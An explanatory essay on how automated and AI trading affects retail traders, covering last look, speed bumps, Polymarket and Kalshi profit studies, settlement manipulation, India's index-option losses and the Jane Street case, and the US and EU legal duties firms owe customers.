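Some evidence suggests that the lag itself does not harm retail traders. Robert Bartlett and Justin McCrary studied the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index from August 2015 to June 2016. Orders that took an existing quote did slightly better when priced from the public feed than from the direct feeds, by an average of $0.0002 a share, or 2 cents on 100 shares, as WatersTechnology's *Front-Running* reports. Stanislav Dolgopolov, the regulatory consultant who wrote the analysis on CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that the Citadel strategies picked individual trades rather than using one feed consistently. The objection seems right, because errors that cancel out on average are harmless only if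 nobody can choose which ones to trade on.

### Last look in currency markets

Currency dealers often openly reserve the right to fill or reject a trade after a customer accepts their quote. This practice, called "last look", lets the dealer hold the request for a fraction of a second before deciding. B2Broker's *Latency Arbitrage Explained for Institutional Brokers* recommends last-look filters as a defense against traders who exploit delayed prices.

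Whether last look is fair depends on the dealer's rule for rejecting requests. Suppose a customer asks to buy €100,000 at $1.1002, and while the dealer waits, the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $0.0003. If the dealer rejects the request, the customer buys at the new price. The table shows the customer's gain or loss compared with someone who bought at the new price.

| Dealer's rule | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
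|---|---|---|---|
| Fill every request | +$30 | −$30 | $0 |
| Reject only if the price rose | $0 | −$30 | −$15 |
| Reject after a move either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A one-sided rule costs this customer an average of $15 per request, although every completed trade took place at the quoted price. The customer would have to track the rejections to notice this loss.

A sniper asks to buy only when the price has already risen, so a dealer that fills every request loses $30 each time. Rejecting requests after a price move in either direction prevents this loss just as well as rejecting them only after moves that hurt the dealer. Protection from snipers therefore can't justify the one-sided rule, and it is an even weaker argument when the customer is a person trading on a phone, who is too slow to snipe.

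Last look, the ability to refuse orders, helps slow dealers a lot. In the model that Adadurov and colleagues fitted to their 2026 data, a market maker that updates its price every 12 seconds would have to refuse at least 84.5% of informed orders to match the spread of one that updates every second and refuses none. Without last look, slow dealers would have to be faster or charge more. This is the best argument for last look, but it only justifies refusing informed orders, not any order that turns out badly for the dealer.

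### Auctions, speed bumps and delays

Budish and colleagues would instead change how the exchange works. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills all matching orders at a single price. In the earlier race, Firm A's and Firm B's orders would be in the same batch, so arriving 11 microseconds sooner would give no advantage. Each firm would have to outbid the other for the 300 shares, up to about $20.06. The market maker would usually have time to cancel, and if it didn't, it would sell at close to the new value. A retail trader who had left an offer at $20.04 unattended would also sell at close to the new value, as long as at least two firms were competing for the shares.

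The evidence for such auctions comes mostly from models and calculations. The 17% saving that Aquilina and colleagues report is an estimate of what would happen if races disappeared, which no exchange in their data had tried. Other researchers, whose work Adadurov and colleagues survey, disagree about how much slower trading would help. Fricke and Gerig found that a typical large US stock would trade best with an auction every few seconds. Menkveld and Zoican found that a faster exchange widens spreads only when news is frequent compared with the arrival of ordinary traders, since speed also lets market makers correct their quotes sooner. Exchanges also make money by selling speed, so they have little reason to abolish its value.

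A speed bump, such as the 350-microsecond delay that the US exchange IEX pioneered, is a smaller change. If an exchange delays everyone equally, the same firm still wins the race, so the delay mainly helps orders that the exchange itself can reprice during the delay.

*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fast trading on the exchange NYSE Amex fell when it introduced a speed bump in 2017. Whether that is good depends on which fast traders left. Across 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, a large increase (one standard deviation) in fast trading that supplies quotes was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in fast trading that takes quotes was associated with 38% higher spreads. These associations don't prove cause, but they suggest slowing only the traders who take quotes.

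The prediction market Polymarket has done this, though its rules have changed over time. It once delayed takers' orders by 500 milliseconds, but MEXC reports that traders noticed the rule had been quietly removed. In January 2026 it began charging takers a fee in its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets to make small pricing errors less profitable to exploit (Chepkova, *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, 2026). By June it had a 250-millisecond delay on takers' orders in its cryptocurrency and finance markets, and it announced that takers could no longer cancel during the delay (*Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming*, 2026).

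The ban on canceling prevents takers from using the delay as a last look. A taker who could cancel could send an order, watch the price for a quarter of a second and go through with the trade only if it had become more attractive. But a delay with no right to cancel favors the maker, who can watch the price and withdraw while an ordinary customer's order is waiting. The delay also does little for people who post orders by hand, because they can't withdraw a stale quote in 250 milliseconds as software can.

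## What retail traders lose to automated ones

Contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi have a known final value. Polymarket also records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can add up every account's gains and losses. Much of the best evidence on what people lose to automated traders therefore comes from prediction markets rather than stock markets.

### Right more often and still losing

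Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, studied 222 million Polymarket trades. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money. Accounts he classed as automated picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, according to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*.

This is possible because the price matters as much as the pick. Suppose two people buy contracts at different prices:

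| | Price paid | How often the contract wins | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late buyer | 85 cents | 80% | 5 cents lost |
| Early buyer | 50 cents | 55% | 5 cents gained |

The late buyer is right far more often but needs to be right 85% of the time to break even. Anyone who mostly buys favorites will pick many winners without forecasting skill.

Della Vedova splits each result into direction (did the trader pick the right side?) and execution (did the trader get a good price?). One way to write such a split is

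payoff − price paid = (payoff − benchmark price) + (benchmark price − price paid)

Suppose two traders buy a contract that pays $1 if it wins, one at 85 cents and the other at 50 cents, and the benchmark price is 70 cents. If the contract wins, both earn 30 cents for direction. The trader who paid 85 cents loses 15 cents on execution and ends up with a profit of 15 cents, while the one who paid 50 cents gains 20 cents on execution and ends up with a profit of 50 cents. Among human traders, Della Vedova found almost no relation between skill at direction and skill at execution, and no group picked winners more often than market prices implied. The conventional benchmark, a volume-weighted average price, produced a spurious negative correlation between the two skills.

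About 70% of the bots' advantage came from timing. On average, they opened positions more than eight days before the outcome, while casual traders opened theirs about three days before. The rest came from better order placement, including limit orders that earned the spread instead of paying it.

Good timing may itself reflect information, despite the paper's subtitle, "Execution, not Information". If prices were fair at every moment, buying early would bring no advantage, because a 50-cent contract would be worth 50 cents on average and an 85-cent contract 85 cents. Either the bots bought contracts that were too cheap, which takes some forecasting skill, or retail traders later bought contracts that were too expensive, which any counterparty could have profited from.

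Della Vedova also examined 14.1 million stock option contracts. Predicting direction and executing trades well were separate skills there too, but the more accurate traders made more money. Losing money despite predicting correctly may therefore be specific to simple bets, where the only choice is which side to take.

### Most bots lose too

Della Vedova counts an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* lists 73,935 such accounts out of nearly 2 million.

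The 1,000-trade rule measures activity, which is only a clue that software is trading. A compulsive gambler can make 1,000 trades by hand, while a language-model agent that trades twice a day may count as retail. The rule may also overstate how well bots do, because people who lose their money early tend to stop before they reach 1,000 trades. Some of the activity is probably fake, too. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University flagged 14% of Polymarket's accounts for likely wash trading, in which accounts under common control trade with each other.

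In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Bloomberg's Silverman, Popper and Patino applied the same rule to every account active since the start of 2025. The bots together made $131 million, and everyone else lost that amount. Most of the gains went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. Most bots lost money, as they did in Della Vedova's data, so handing an account to software is not by itself a reason to expect a profit.

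Gains are just as concentrated in a larger set of 588 million Polymarket trades, worth $67 billion. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones used market orders. Inside information probably doesn't explain the largest winners' results.

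Accounts of this research differ on how many people lose. Silverman and colleagues report that 69% of traders lost money, while Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), a discussion with three of the researchers, says about 40% made a profit. A blog essay with the same title as the paper, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), adds that only about one loser in five had picked the right direction. If that is correct, bad prices caused the losses of a minority of the losers, and most of the others bet on the wrong side.

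### Makers, takers and long shots

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected about 314,000 purchase prices on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025, covering both sides of 46,282 contracts. The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers.

Both averages are negative, even though one side's loss is the other's gain before fees, because the same number of cents is a larger percentage of a small stake. Suppose a contract on an unlikely event costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time. The person who buys yes loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake, and the person who buys no for 95 cents gains those 2 cents, a return of 2.1%. The two returns average about −19%, although no money has left the market. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's makers gain in cents per contract, so money does flow from takers to makers.

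Real long shots did even worse than the one in the example. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, and takers made 56.5% of those purchases. Makers who bought contracts for 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average. Economists call this pattern the favorite-longshot bias, which has been familiar from racetracks for decades.

Not all makers are automated. According to Kalshi, large institutional market makers account for only about 5% of matched bids, a figure that Bartlett and O'Hara cite. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals.

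### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Some trades make money whatever happens. If yes costs 55 cents and no costs 42 cents, someone who buys both pays 97 cents and receives $1. This also works in an election with many candidates if yes contracts on all of them cost less than $1 in total. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made about $39.6 million this way on Polymarket from April 2024 to April 2025, including about $29 million from markets with several possible outcomes.

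The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million together, and some of the biggest traders bid so often that they looked like bots. One account bought both sides of a contract for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983 on that single trade.

It is unclear how much of this came from retail traders, because the study identifies the winners but not the people who sold to them, some of whom were probably running bots too. The study also groups purchases made up to about an hour apart, so some of the apparent arbitrage may have been two ordinary bets that happened to offset each other.

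### Pushing the settlement price

A trader can also profit by changing the outcome. Polymarket offers a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly down with ten seconds left. A trader buys 20,000 "up" contracts at 8 cents each, for $1,600, then buys enough Bitcoin to push its price up, and loses $2,000 on that Bitcoin when the price falls back. If the push works one time in three, the contracts pay about $6,700 on average, against costs of $3,600.

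Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this soon after the contract launched in February 2026. Net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of a window. Some of the resulting price change reversed within another ten seconds, which would not happen if the trades had reflected real news. In the tenth of windows where the final burst was largest relative to earlier trading, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% in ordinary windows.

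The table shows gains and losses before fees over the first eight weeks:

| Group | Accounts | 1,613 windows with a large final burst | 14,460 other windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else, mostly retail | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These totals partly reflect how the researchers chose the groups. They labeled an account a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them. A group chosen for making money will always show a profit, and the other accounts must then show a loss. The 34% figure is better evidence because it does not depend on who made money.

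In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. After the change, bursts against the favorite succeeded no more often than would be expected by chance, based on ordinary windows. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows during the previous 79 days made $8,000 in the next 79. Some of that drop was to be expected because the researchers had picked these accounts for their earlier success.

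The longer 15-minute contract showed little sign of manipulation even under the old rule. The final burst of Bitcoin trading grew by only about 7%, probably because a late push is less likely to decide the outcome of a longer contract.

### Index options in India

The largest known losses are in India, where millions of people trade options on stock indexes. An index option is a contract whose payout depends on the index's level on a set date, which may be only days or hours away. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, reported in September 2024 that 93% of individuals who traded stock and index futures and options had lost money over the previous three financial years. Their combined net loss was about 1.8 trillion rupees, or $21 billion. SEBI found that 91% lost money in the following financial year, when the combined net loss was about 1.06 trillion rupees.

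SEBI also found that in the year to March 2024, before transaction costs, firms trading for themselves made about 330 billion rupees and foreign investors about 280 billion, while individuals and some smaller groups lost about 610 billion. Algorithmic trading produced 96% of the trading firms' profits and 97% of the foreign investors'. These figures don't show why individuals lost money. If people pay too much for options that usually expire worthless, a seller can profit without being fast or well informed.

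In a July 2025 order, SEBI alleged that the US trading firm Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures in the banks that make up the Bank Nifty index on January 17, 2024, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile, the firm built a position in index options, about 7.3 times as large, that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures. SEBI calculated that the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on them and made about 7.3 billion on the options.

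Jane Street denies manipulation and describes the trading as index arbitrage, in which a firm buys shares and sells options when the two imply different levels for the same index. Index arbitrage is common and useful, but its two positions should roughly offset each other, and by SEBI's figures Jane Street's were far from offsetting. The firm would need to explain why its options position was so much larger than its position in shares.

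SEBI barred Jane Street from the market in the July order, then let it resume trading after it put $567 million in escrow (Mudgill, 2025, *Jane Street market manipulation case*). The firm is appealing to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). But the exchange's review covered only trades in a handful of stocks during the first hour of trading, according to Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street*.

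In October 2026 Jane Street was asking for order logs and details of its counterparties, while SEBI argued that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). On October 21 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. The tribunal has not yet decided whether manipulation took place. The counterparty records could also help show how much of the firm's gain came from individuals.

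### How much of the loss comes from the counterparty's edge

One way to separate the causes of retail traders' losses is to ask which losses would remain if their counterparty were a slow person with no special knowledge.

Retail traders would pay fees even without automated counterparties. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers $0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee was 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and never more than about 7% of the price, so fees explain less than a third of the 22-point gap between makers' and takers' returns. Fees matter more in India, where SEBI estimated that individuals paid about 500 billion rupees in transaction costs over the three years, more than a quarter of their net losses.

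Losses on long shots would remain too. Someone who pays 5 cents for a contract worth 3 cents loses 2 cents, whoever sells it. An automated maker may be better at finding such buyers, but it did not create the mispricing.

Losses on each trade add up when people overtrade. In the ordinary five-minute Bitcoin windows, retail traders together lost an average of $221, or roughly 13 cents per participant. There are 288 windows in a day, so someone who lost that much in every one would lose almost $38 a day. People also lost heavily this way before today's trading agents existed. Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean's *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009) found that trading cost individuals in Taiwan 3.8 percentage points of return a year in the late 1990s. Commissions and taxes made up about two-thirds of that cost.

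Retail traders' losses to faster or manipulative counterparties vary widely between markets. In the five-minute Bitcoin contract, windows with a suspicious burst of trading accounted for about 70% of retail losses before fees, although some of those losses would have happened anyway. In London shares, races for stale quotes cost individuals about 0.005% of the value they traded. Much of the difference comes from the product, because a few seconds of buying can decide a five-minute bet but hardly matter to someone who will hold a share for years.

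### What retail would pay without automated makers

None of these studies covers a market before and after its automated makers left, so what would happen without them is partly guesswork. Human makers would probably charge more, because they cannot withdraw a quote as quickly when news arrives. The five-minute Bitcoin contract gives some idea of what happens when makers pull back. In windows that were still undecided near the end, about 64% fewer contracts were on offer close to the midpoint than in other windows, which Dai and colleagues attribute to makers' fear of a push. Anyone making a large trade then would have paid more.

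A traditional bookmaker with equal bets on both sides keeps about 4.5% of the money staked, because at standard US odds a customer risks $110 to win $100. The $133 million earned by the bots Della Vedova studied is about 0.2% of the $67 billion in trading that Akey and colleagues counted over a similar period. Much of that volume is bots trading with each other, so people lose more than 0.2% of what they trade, but the rate could be several times higher and still be below the bookmaker's 4.5%.

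Lower costs per trade have not clearly left people better off. Polymarket users lose money at about the same rate as online gamblers at ordinary sportsbooks, according to a Washington Post analysis described in FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026). Lower costs help little if people respond by trading more or buying long shots.

Retail traders could try to earn the makers' profits by posting limit orders. But on Kalshi, makers who bought contracts for 10 cents or less also lost money, and faster traders can take advantage of a person's waiting orders.

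## What the law requires of the better informed party

Legal duties depend mainly on the relationship between the two sides, and much less on how much more one side knows. A fast agent that buys from a person at a price that went stale a millisecond earlier usually breaks no law, but taking the same profit may be illegal if that person is a customer of the firm running the agent.

The duties fall on the firm, because software can't hold legal obligations. FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral and expects brokerage firms to comply with them when they use generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A wholesaler therefore can't excuse a bad price by saying that a model chose it.

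From weakest to strongest, the main duties in US law are:

| Relationship | Duty | What the firm's agent may do with better information |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers on an exchange | No deception or manipulation | Trade on it without sharing it |
| Dealer and customer | Fair dealing | Earn a profit at a price reasonably close to the market |
| Firm executing a customer's order | Best execution | Earn a profit after reasonable efforts to find the customer the best market |
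| Adviser and client | Loyalty | Trade against the client only with the client's informed consent |

The duties add up, so an adviser may not deceive a client or charge an unfair price either.

### Strangers on an exchange

Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printing company that prepared documents for takeover bids. The documents concealed the names of the target companies, but he worked out several of them, bought their shares before the bids became public, and made a little over $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him of securities fraud, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). He had not lied to the sellers, and silence is fraud only if one side owes the other a duty to speak, which knowing more does not create. Chiarella had no such duty because he was not an insider of the target companies and the sellers had never placed trust in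 him.

An agent trading on an exchange is in much the same position. It has no relationship with the person whose bid it accepts, so its firm need not warn them that the bid is out of date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, has a similar anti-fraud rule for derivatives, under which traders need not disclose what they know unless silence would make something they have already said misleading.

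The law limits where a trader's information may come from. A company's executives owe a duty to its shareholders and must either disclose important news or refrain from trading. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a person commits fraud by trading on information taken in breach of a duty to its source. O'Hagan, a lawyer, traded on his firm's knowledge of a client's planned takeover, breaching his duty to the firm and its client rather than any duty to the strangers who sold to him. Someone who gives an AI agent an employer's secrets to trade on could be liable in the same way.

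The EU is stricter. Its Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on inside information by anyone who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, whatever their relationship to the company. Chiarella would probably have lost there. But inside information is by definition nonpublic, so neither system stops an agent from reading public news faster than a person can.

Deception is illegal, and it includes half-truths. The SEC penalized Citadel Securities for how it had described its handling of market orders, some of which went through two algorithms called FastFill and SmartProvide. Manipulation is also illegal, but the law usually requires intent, which is hard to prove for a trained agent.

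### Dealers and their customers

In the early 1940s the New York dealer Charles Hughes & Co. sold shares at 16% to 41% above the market price without telling its customers what the market price was. Many of the customers were widows who knew little about investing. A federal appeals court ruled in 1943 that this was fraud. A securities dealer implies by opening for business, or "hanging out its shingle", that it will treat customers fairly and that its prices are reasonably related to the market. If its prices are not, and it does not disclose this, the implied statement is false.

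Under the shingle theory, an unfair price is a form of deception even if the dealer said nothing about it. The customer therefore has a claim that a stranger on an exchange would not have.

FINRA's Rule 2121 requires a dealer selling to a customer from its own account to charge a price that is fair given market conditions, the dealer's expenses and its right to a profit. Under a guideline that dates from 1943, a markup of more than 5% needs a good explanation, and a smaller one can still be unfair. On a share worth $20.02, 5% is about a dollar, while the wholesaler that sold at $20.03 charged one cent. The guideline therefore hardly restrains an agent that prices heavily traded shares. It matters more where prices are hard to see, and FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a separate chapter on fair prices for bonds and similar products.

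Another FINRA rule, 5320, bars firms from trading ahead of their customers. Suppose a firm is holding a customer's order to buy 100 shares at $20.01 or less. If the firm buys shares for itself at $20.00, it must immediately sell the customer 100 shares, or as many as it bought if that is fewer, at $20.00 or less. The rule exempts a trading desk that does not know about the order because the firm keeps that information from it. A firm whose agent sees customers' waiting orders and also trades for the firm could hardly rely on that exemption. A firm that trains one model on data from both customers' orders and its own trading may find it hard to show that it still keeps order information from the desk.

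The CFTC's rule for swap dealers, 17 CFR 23.433, requires them to communicate with counterparties in a fair and balanced way and in good faith, but it does not limit the prices they charge. It would cover a dealer's chat agent that described the possible gains on a swap and left out the possible losses. The rule mainly protects companies and funds, because US law generally bars ordinary individuals from trading swaps away from an exchange.

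### Firms that execute orders

The duty of best execution goes further by requiring a firm to look beyond its own price. Under FINRA's Rule 5310, the firm must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the customer's price is as favorable as possible under the conditions at the time. The rule also protects customers of other brokers, so a wholesaler that accepts a retail order for handling owes best execution to the retail customer, who may never have heard of the wholesaler.

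FINRA exempts a market maker from the duty of best execution when another broker simply accepts its quote. A wholesaler owes the buyer best execution if Robinhood sends it the 100-share order to handle, but not if the same order reaches the wholesaler's displayed offer on an exchange, where the firm is only the seller.

Best execution probably does not require the wholesaler's agent to sell at $20.03 rather than $20.039. The duty is one of diligence, and the agent's price is compared with prices in other markets, not with the lowest price at which the firm would still make money. If nobody else would reliably have sold for less than $20.039, the agent has done enough. The buyer's protection against a slightly worse price comes mostly from the broker's own duty to review prices. A broker that does not compare markets for each order must review the prices its customers get at least every quarter.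 If a rival wholesaler keeps selling at $20.03, the broker should notice and either send orders there or have a good reason not to.

In the EU, Article 27 of MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for clients. For a retail client, the result is measured by total cost, which includes the price and all the expenses of the trade. The first version of the law, which applied from 2007, required only reasonable steps.

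### Advisers

In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court considered an investment adviser that bought shares, recommended them to its newsletter subscribers, and sold after the price rose. The Court held that the adviser had to tell its clients about this practice, even though nobody had shown that the advice was bad.

An adviser may not put its own interest ahead of the client's and must disclose conflicts clearly enough for the client to consent to them. Before an adviser sells a security to a client from its own account, it must also give the client written notice of that trade and obtain the client's consent. A wholesaler could not meet this requirement, because its agent fills orders in a fraction of a second for people it cannot contact.

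Brokers who recommend investments to retail customers fall between these positions. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, they must act in the customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but not when the customer picks a share alone. This distinction matters a great deal when an AI agent picks for the customer.

### The four-fold test

Many dealers quote a price that the customer can take or leave. Before the first MiFID came into force, European regulators disagreed about whether these dealers owe best execution. The UK regulator suggested that they often do not, because they have no client and have received no order. Others objected that the law exempts only trades with "eligible counterparties", such as banks.

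The European Commission's *Commission answers to CESR scope issues under MiFID and the implementing directive* (2007) made the duty depend on whether the client is justified in relying on the firm to look after the price and the other terms of the trade. Four factors, weighed together, help to decide this:

| Factor | Suggests that the firm owes best execution | Suggests that it does not |
|---|---|---|
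| Who initiated the trade | The firm approached the client | The client approached the firm |
| Market practice | Clients usually rely on one firm | Clients usually ask several dealers for quotes |
| Transparency | The firm can see market prices but the client can't easily | Both can see them |
| What the firm said or agreed | It led the client to expect help with the price | It made clear that it was only the other side of the trade |

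In ordinary circumstances, the answer is likely to be yes for a retail client and no for a professional in a wholesale market. The Commission also warned firms against using standard terms to misdescribe a relationship. The document is a nonbinding opinion from the Commission's staff, and it interprets a directive that the EU has since replaced. Firms still use the test in their policies under MiFID II.

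When a client asks for 100 shares and the firm sells them from its own holdings while deciding how to carry out the order, best execution applies without the four-factor test. If the client instead asks for a quote and accepts it, best execution typically does not apply unless the four factors show reliance. In a chat window, the difference can depend on the interface design. "Buy €10,000 of that bond for me" is an instruction, while tapping "accept" under a price looks like agreeing to a quote. A firm could therefore move customers from one category to the other by adding a button, although the warning about economic reality should make regulators skeptical of such a change.

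### An AI agent that quotes the only price in sight

Suppose a dealer's AI agent messages a saver in Lyon and offers €10,000 of a corporate bond for €10,150. Dealers are trading the bond among themselves at €10,030, but the saver cannot see that price. She accepts and pays €120 more than a dealer would have.

The agent started the conversation. Savers do not normally ask five dealers for quotes on a bond, and only the firm can see the market price. If the firm's terms state that it acts purely as the seller, that counts in its favor but does not outweigh the other factors. The firm would almost certainly owe this saver best execution.

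Several features of AI agents make reliance more likely. An agent can contact thousands of people at almost no cost, so the firm will more often be the one that initiates the trade. If the saver asks for a quote ten minutes after the agent sends her a notification, it would be odd to say that she made the first approach. What the agent tells her is also information from the firm. If the agent promises to look for a good price, it encourages the reliance that the written terms deny. And an agent that sets a separate price for each customer makes the market less transparent, because savers can no longer learn much by comparing the prices they were offered.

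The answer could be different for someone who starts a trade in a share-trading app after seeing live exchange prices and asking two dealers for quotes. A retail client is still presumed to rely on the dealer, but here the dealer has a real argument against that presumption.

US law covers the saver more easily. Rule 5310 applies to trades "for or with" a customer, so a US dealer selling to its own customer owes best execution whether or not the customer relies on the dealer. The fair-pricing rule also applies.

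### What the EU's 2026 rules add

Once best execution applies, the dealer in Lyon has to know whether €10,150 is a fair price. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026), adopted on April 14, sets out how to check. A firm that fills clients' orders while dealing on own account must compare its price with the market price at the time of the trade. If there is no reliable market price, it must use the prices of similar or related products. It may use its own pricing model only if those are missing too.

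This order matters for a trained agent because its own estimate of a bond's value might be the most accurate number available, but might also be the most convenient for the firm. In the example there is a market price, so the firm has to explain the extra €120 relative to that price, not its model's estimate. However, the regulation sets no maximum markup, and firms choose how far their prices may deviate from the market data before their own monitoring flags them.

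The rules on order routing are tighter. For retail clients, a firm may consider only factors that directly affect the client's total cost. It must describe the main features of any automatic routing system and explain how it ensures that the system uses the right factors. A router trained with a reward that included the firm's own revenue would be hard to defend under these rules, even if it usually routed orders well.

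Under the regulation, if a client specifically instructs the firm to use a particular venue, the firm follows that instruction but still owes best execution on everything the client left open. A firm that offers retail clients a choice of venue must explain how it avoids steering them toward one. This would apply to a broker's chat agent that suggests the firm's own platform and records the client's "yes" as an instruction.

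Firms have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so they will not have to comply before late 2027.

### The order protection rule

Since 2005, the US has also had a firmer rule than best execution. Rule 611 of the SEC's Regulation NMS, the order protection rule, requires trading venues and wholesalers to have procedures that prevent trades at prices worse than the best quote on any exchange. If an exchange is offering shares at $20.04, a wholesaler generally can't sell them to a customer at $20.05. Unlike a duty to be reasonably diligent, this is a limit an agent can check before every trade.

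The rule also helps people who post orders. If someone bids $20.01 for 100 shares and that is the best bid on its exchange, other venues may not buy shares at $20.00 instead. A bid for 50 shares would not be protected, because the rule covers only standard-sized quotes, which for a $20 share means at least 100 shares.

The rule against trading at prices worse than an exchange's quote has never done much to protect slower traders from faster ones. It lets a venue trade at a worse price than an exchange's current quote if, at some point in the previous second, the exchange's quote was no better than the trade price. In the FastFill example, the firm sold at $10.009 although a direct feed showed $10.00. If the exchange had still been showing $10.01 a few milliseconds earlier, this exception would have covered the trade.

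On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, along with a related ban on quotes that match or cross those on other exchanges. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues mainly that markets are now so fast and well connected that brokers can find the best price without the rule, and that the rule has added cost and complexity. Because every exchange's best quote counts, brokers have to connect to every exchange, directly or indirectly. The number of exchanges has grown from about eight in 2005 to 17 now, with three more approved. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to all of them spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Large investors also complain that they may have to trade with a tiny order on a distant exchange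 first, which can alert others that a big order is coming.

Much of the securities industry agrees. In *ASA Submits Comments on SEC Proposal to Rescind Rule 611*, the American Securities Association supports repeal and says the rule has scattered trading across too many venues. WilmerHale reports that at least one large retail broker also backed repeal at an SEC roundtable, arguing that competition and best execution are enough to protect its customers.

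Opponents include Citadel Securities, the investor group Better Markets and five Democratic senators, who wrote that repeal would raise costs for retail investors. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that the SEC itself expects no significant change in the average quality of retail market orders but accepts that some customers could get worse prices. Citadel Securities has its own reasons to care about displayed quotes, since it measures the price improvement it gives against them. Its opposition is still notable because a wholesaler might be expected to welcome fewer limits on its prices.

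The SEC estimates the benefits at $54 million to $77 million a year, which is small compared with the amount of trading at stake. US retail investors traded about $5.4 trillion of shares and funds in 2025. If their prices worsened by an average of 0.0014%, or about 3 cents on a $2,000 order, they would lose as much as the whole market is expected to save. That loss would be a transfer from the less informed side to the better informed one, not a waste. Nobody yet knows whether retail prices would move by even that much.

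The argument therefore depends on how well best execution works on its own. One roundtable participant called it "neither enforced nor enforceable". Robert Colby, FINRA's chief legal officer, told the SEC that without Rule 611, the two regulators would have to work out interpretations that give the duty substance. The industry group SIFMA, which wants the benefits of repeal, also asked for a workable best-execution framework before the change takes effect. FINRA has started this work and took comments on modernizing its guidance until September 25.

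The SEC received about 1,200 comments on its proposal. Gayed reports that Jamie Selway, who heads its trading division, said in October that a decision would probably come in the first quarter of 2027, together with recommendations on exchange fees and the minimum price steps for quotes. Until then, Rule 611 still applies.

### Two proposals that the SEC withdrew

The SEC wants to rely more on brokers' duty of best execution, a year after it dropped a plan to strengthen that duty. In December 2022 it had proposed its own best-execution rule to apply alongside FINRA's. When brokers had a conflict of interest in handling a retail customer's order, for example because they filled it from their own account or took payment for sending it elsewhere, they would have had to consider more markets and keep records of how they handled the conflict.

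A July 2023 proposal covered predictive analytics, meaning software that forecasts or steers what investors do. If such software put a firm's interest ahead of an investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, and that US securities law has traditionally let investors accept a conflict once they know about it.

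The SEC withdrew both proposals in June 2025. The analytics rule would have addressed a broker's chat agent that learned which messages make people trade more. It would probably have had less effect on a wholesaler's pricing agent, because it concerned firms' interactions with investors and a wholesaler never communicates with the person who placed the order.

### When the customer brings an agent

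A retail trader's own agent is supposed to be on the customer's side, so it raises a different problem, which is who is responsible if it makes a bad trade. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* states that "all investment decisions are yours", including trades the agent places without asking. By one count in Finder, about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, or roughly $8,000 each.

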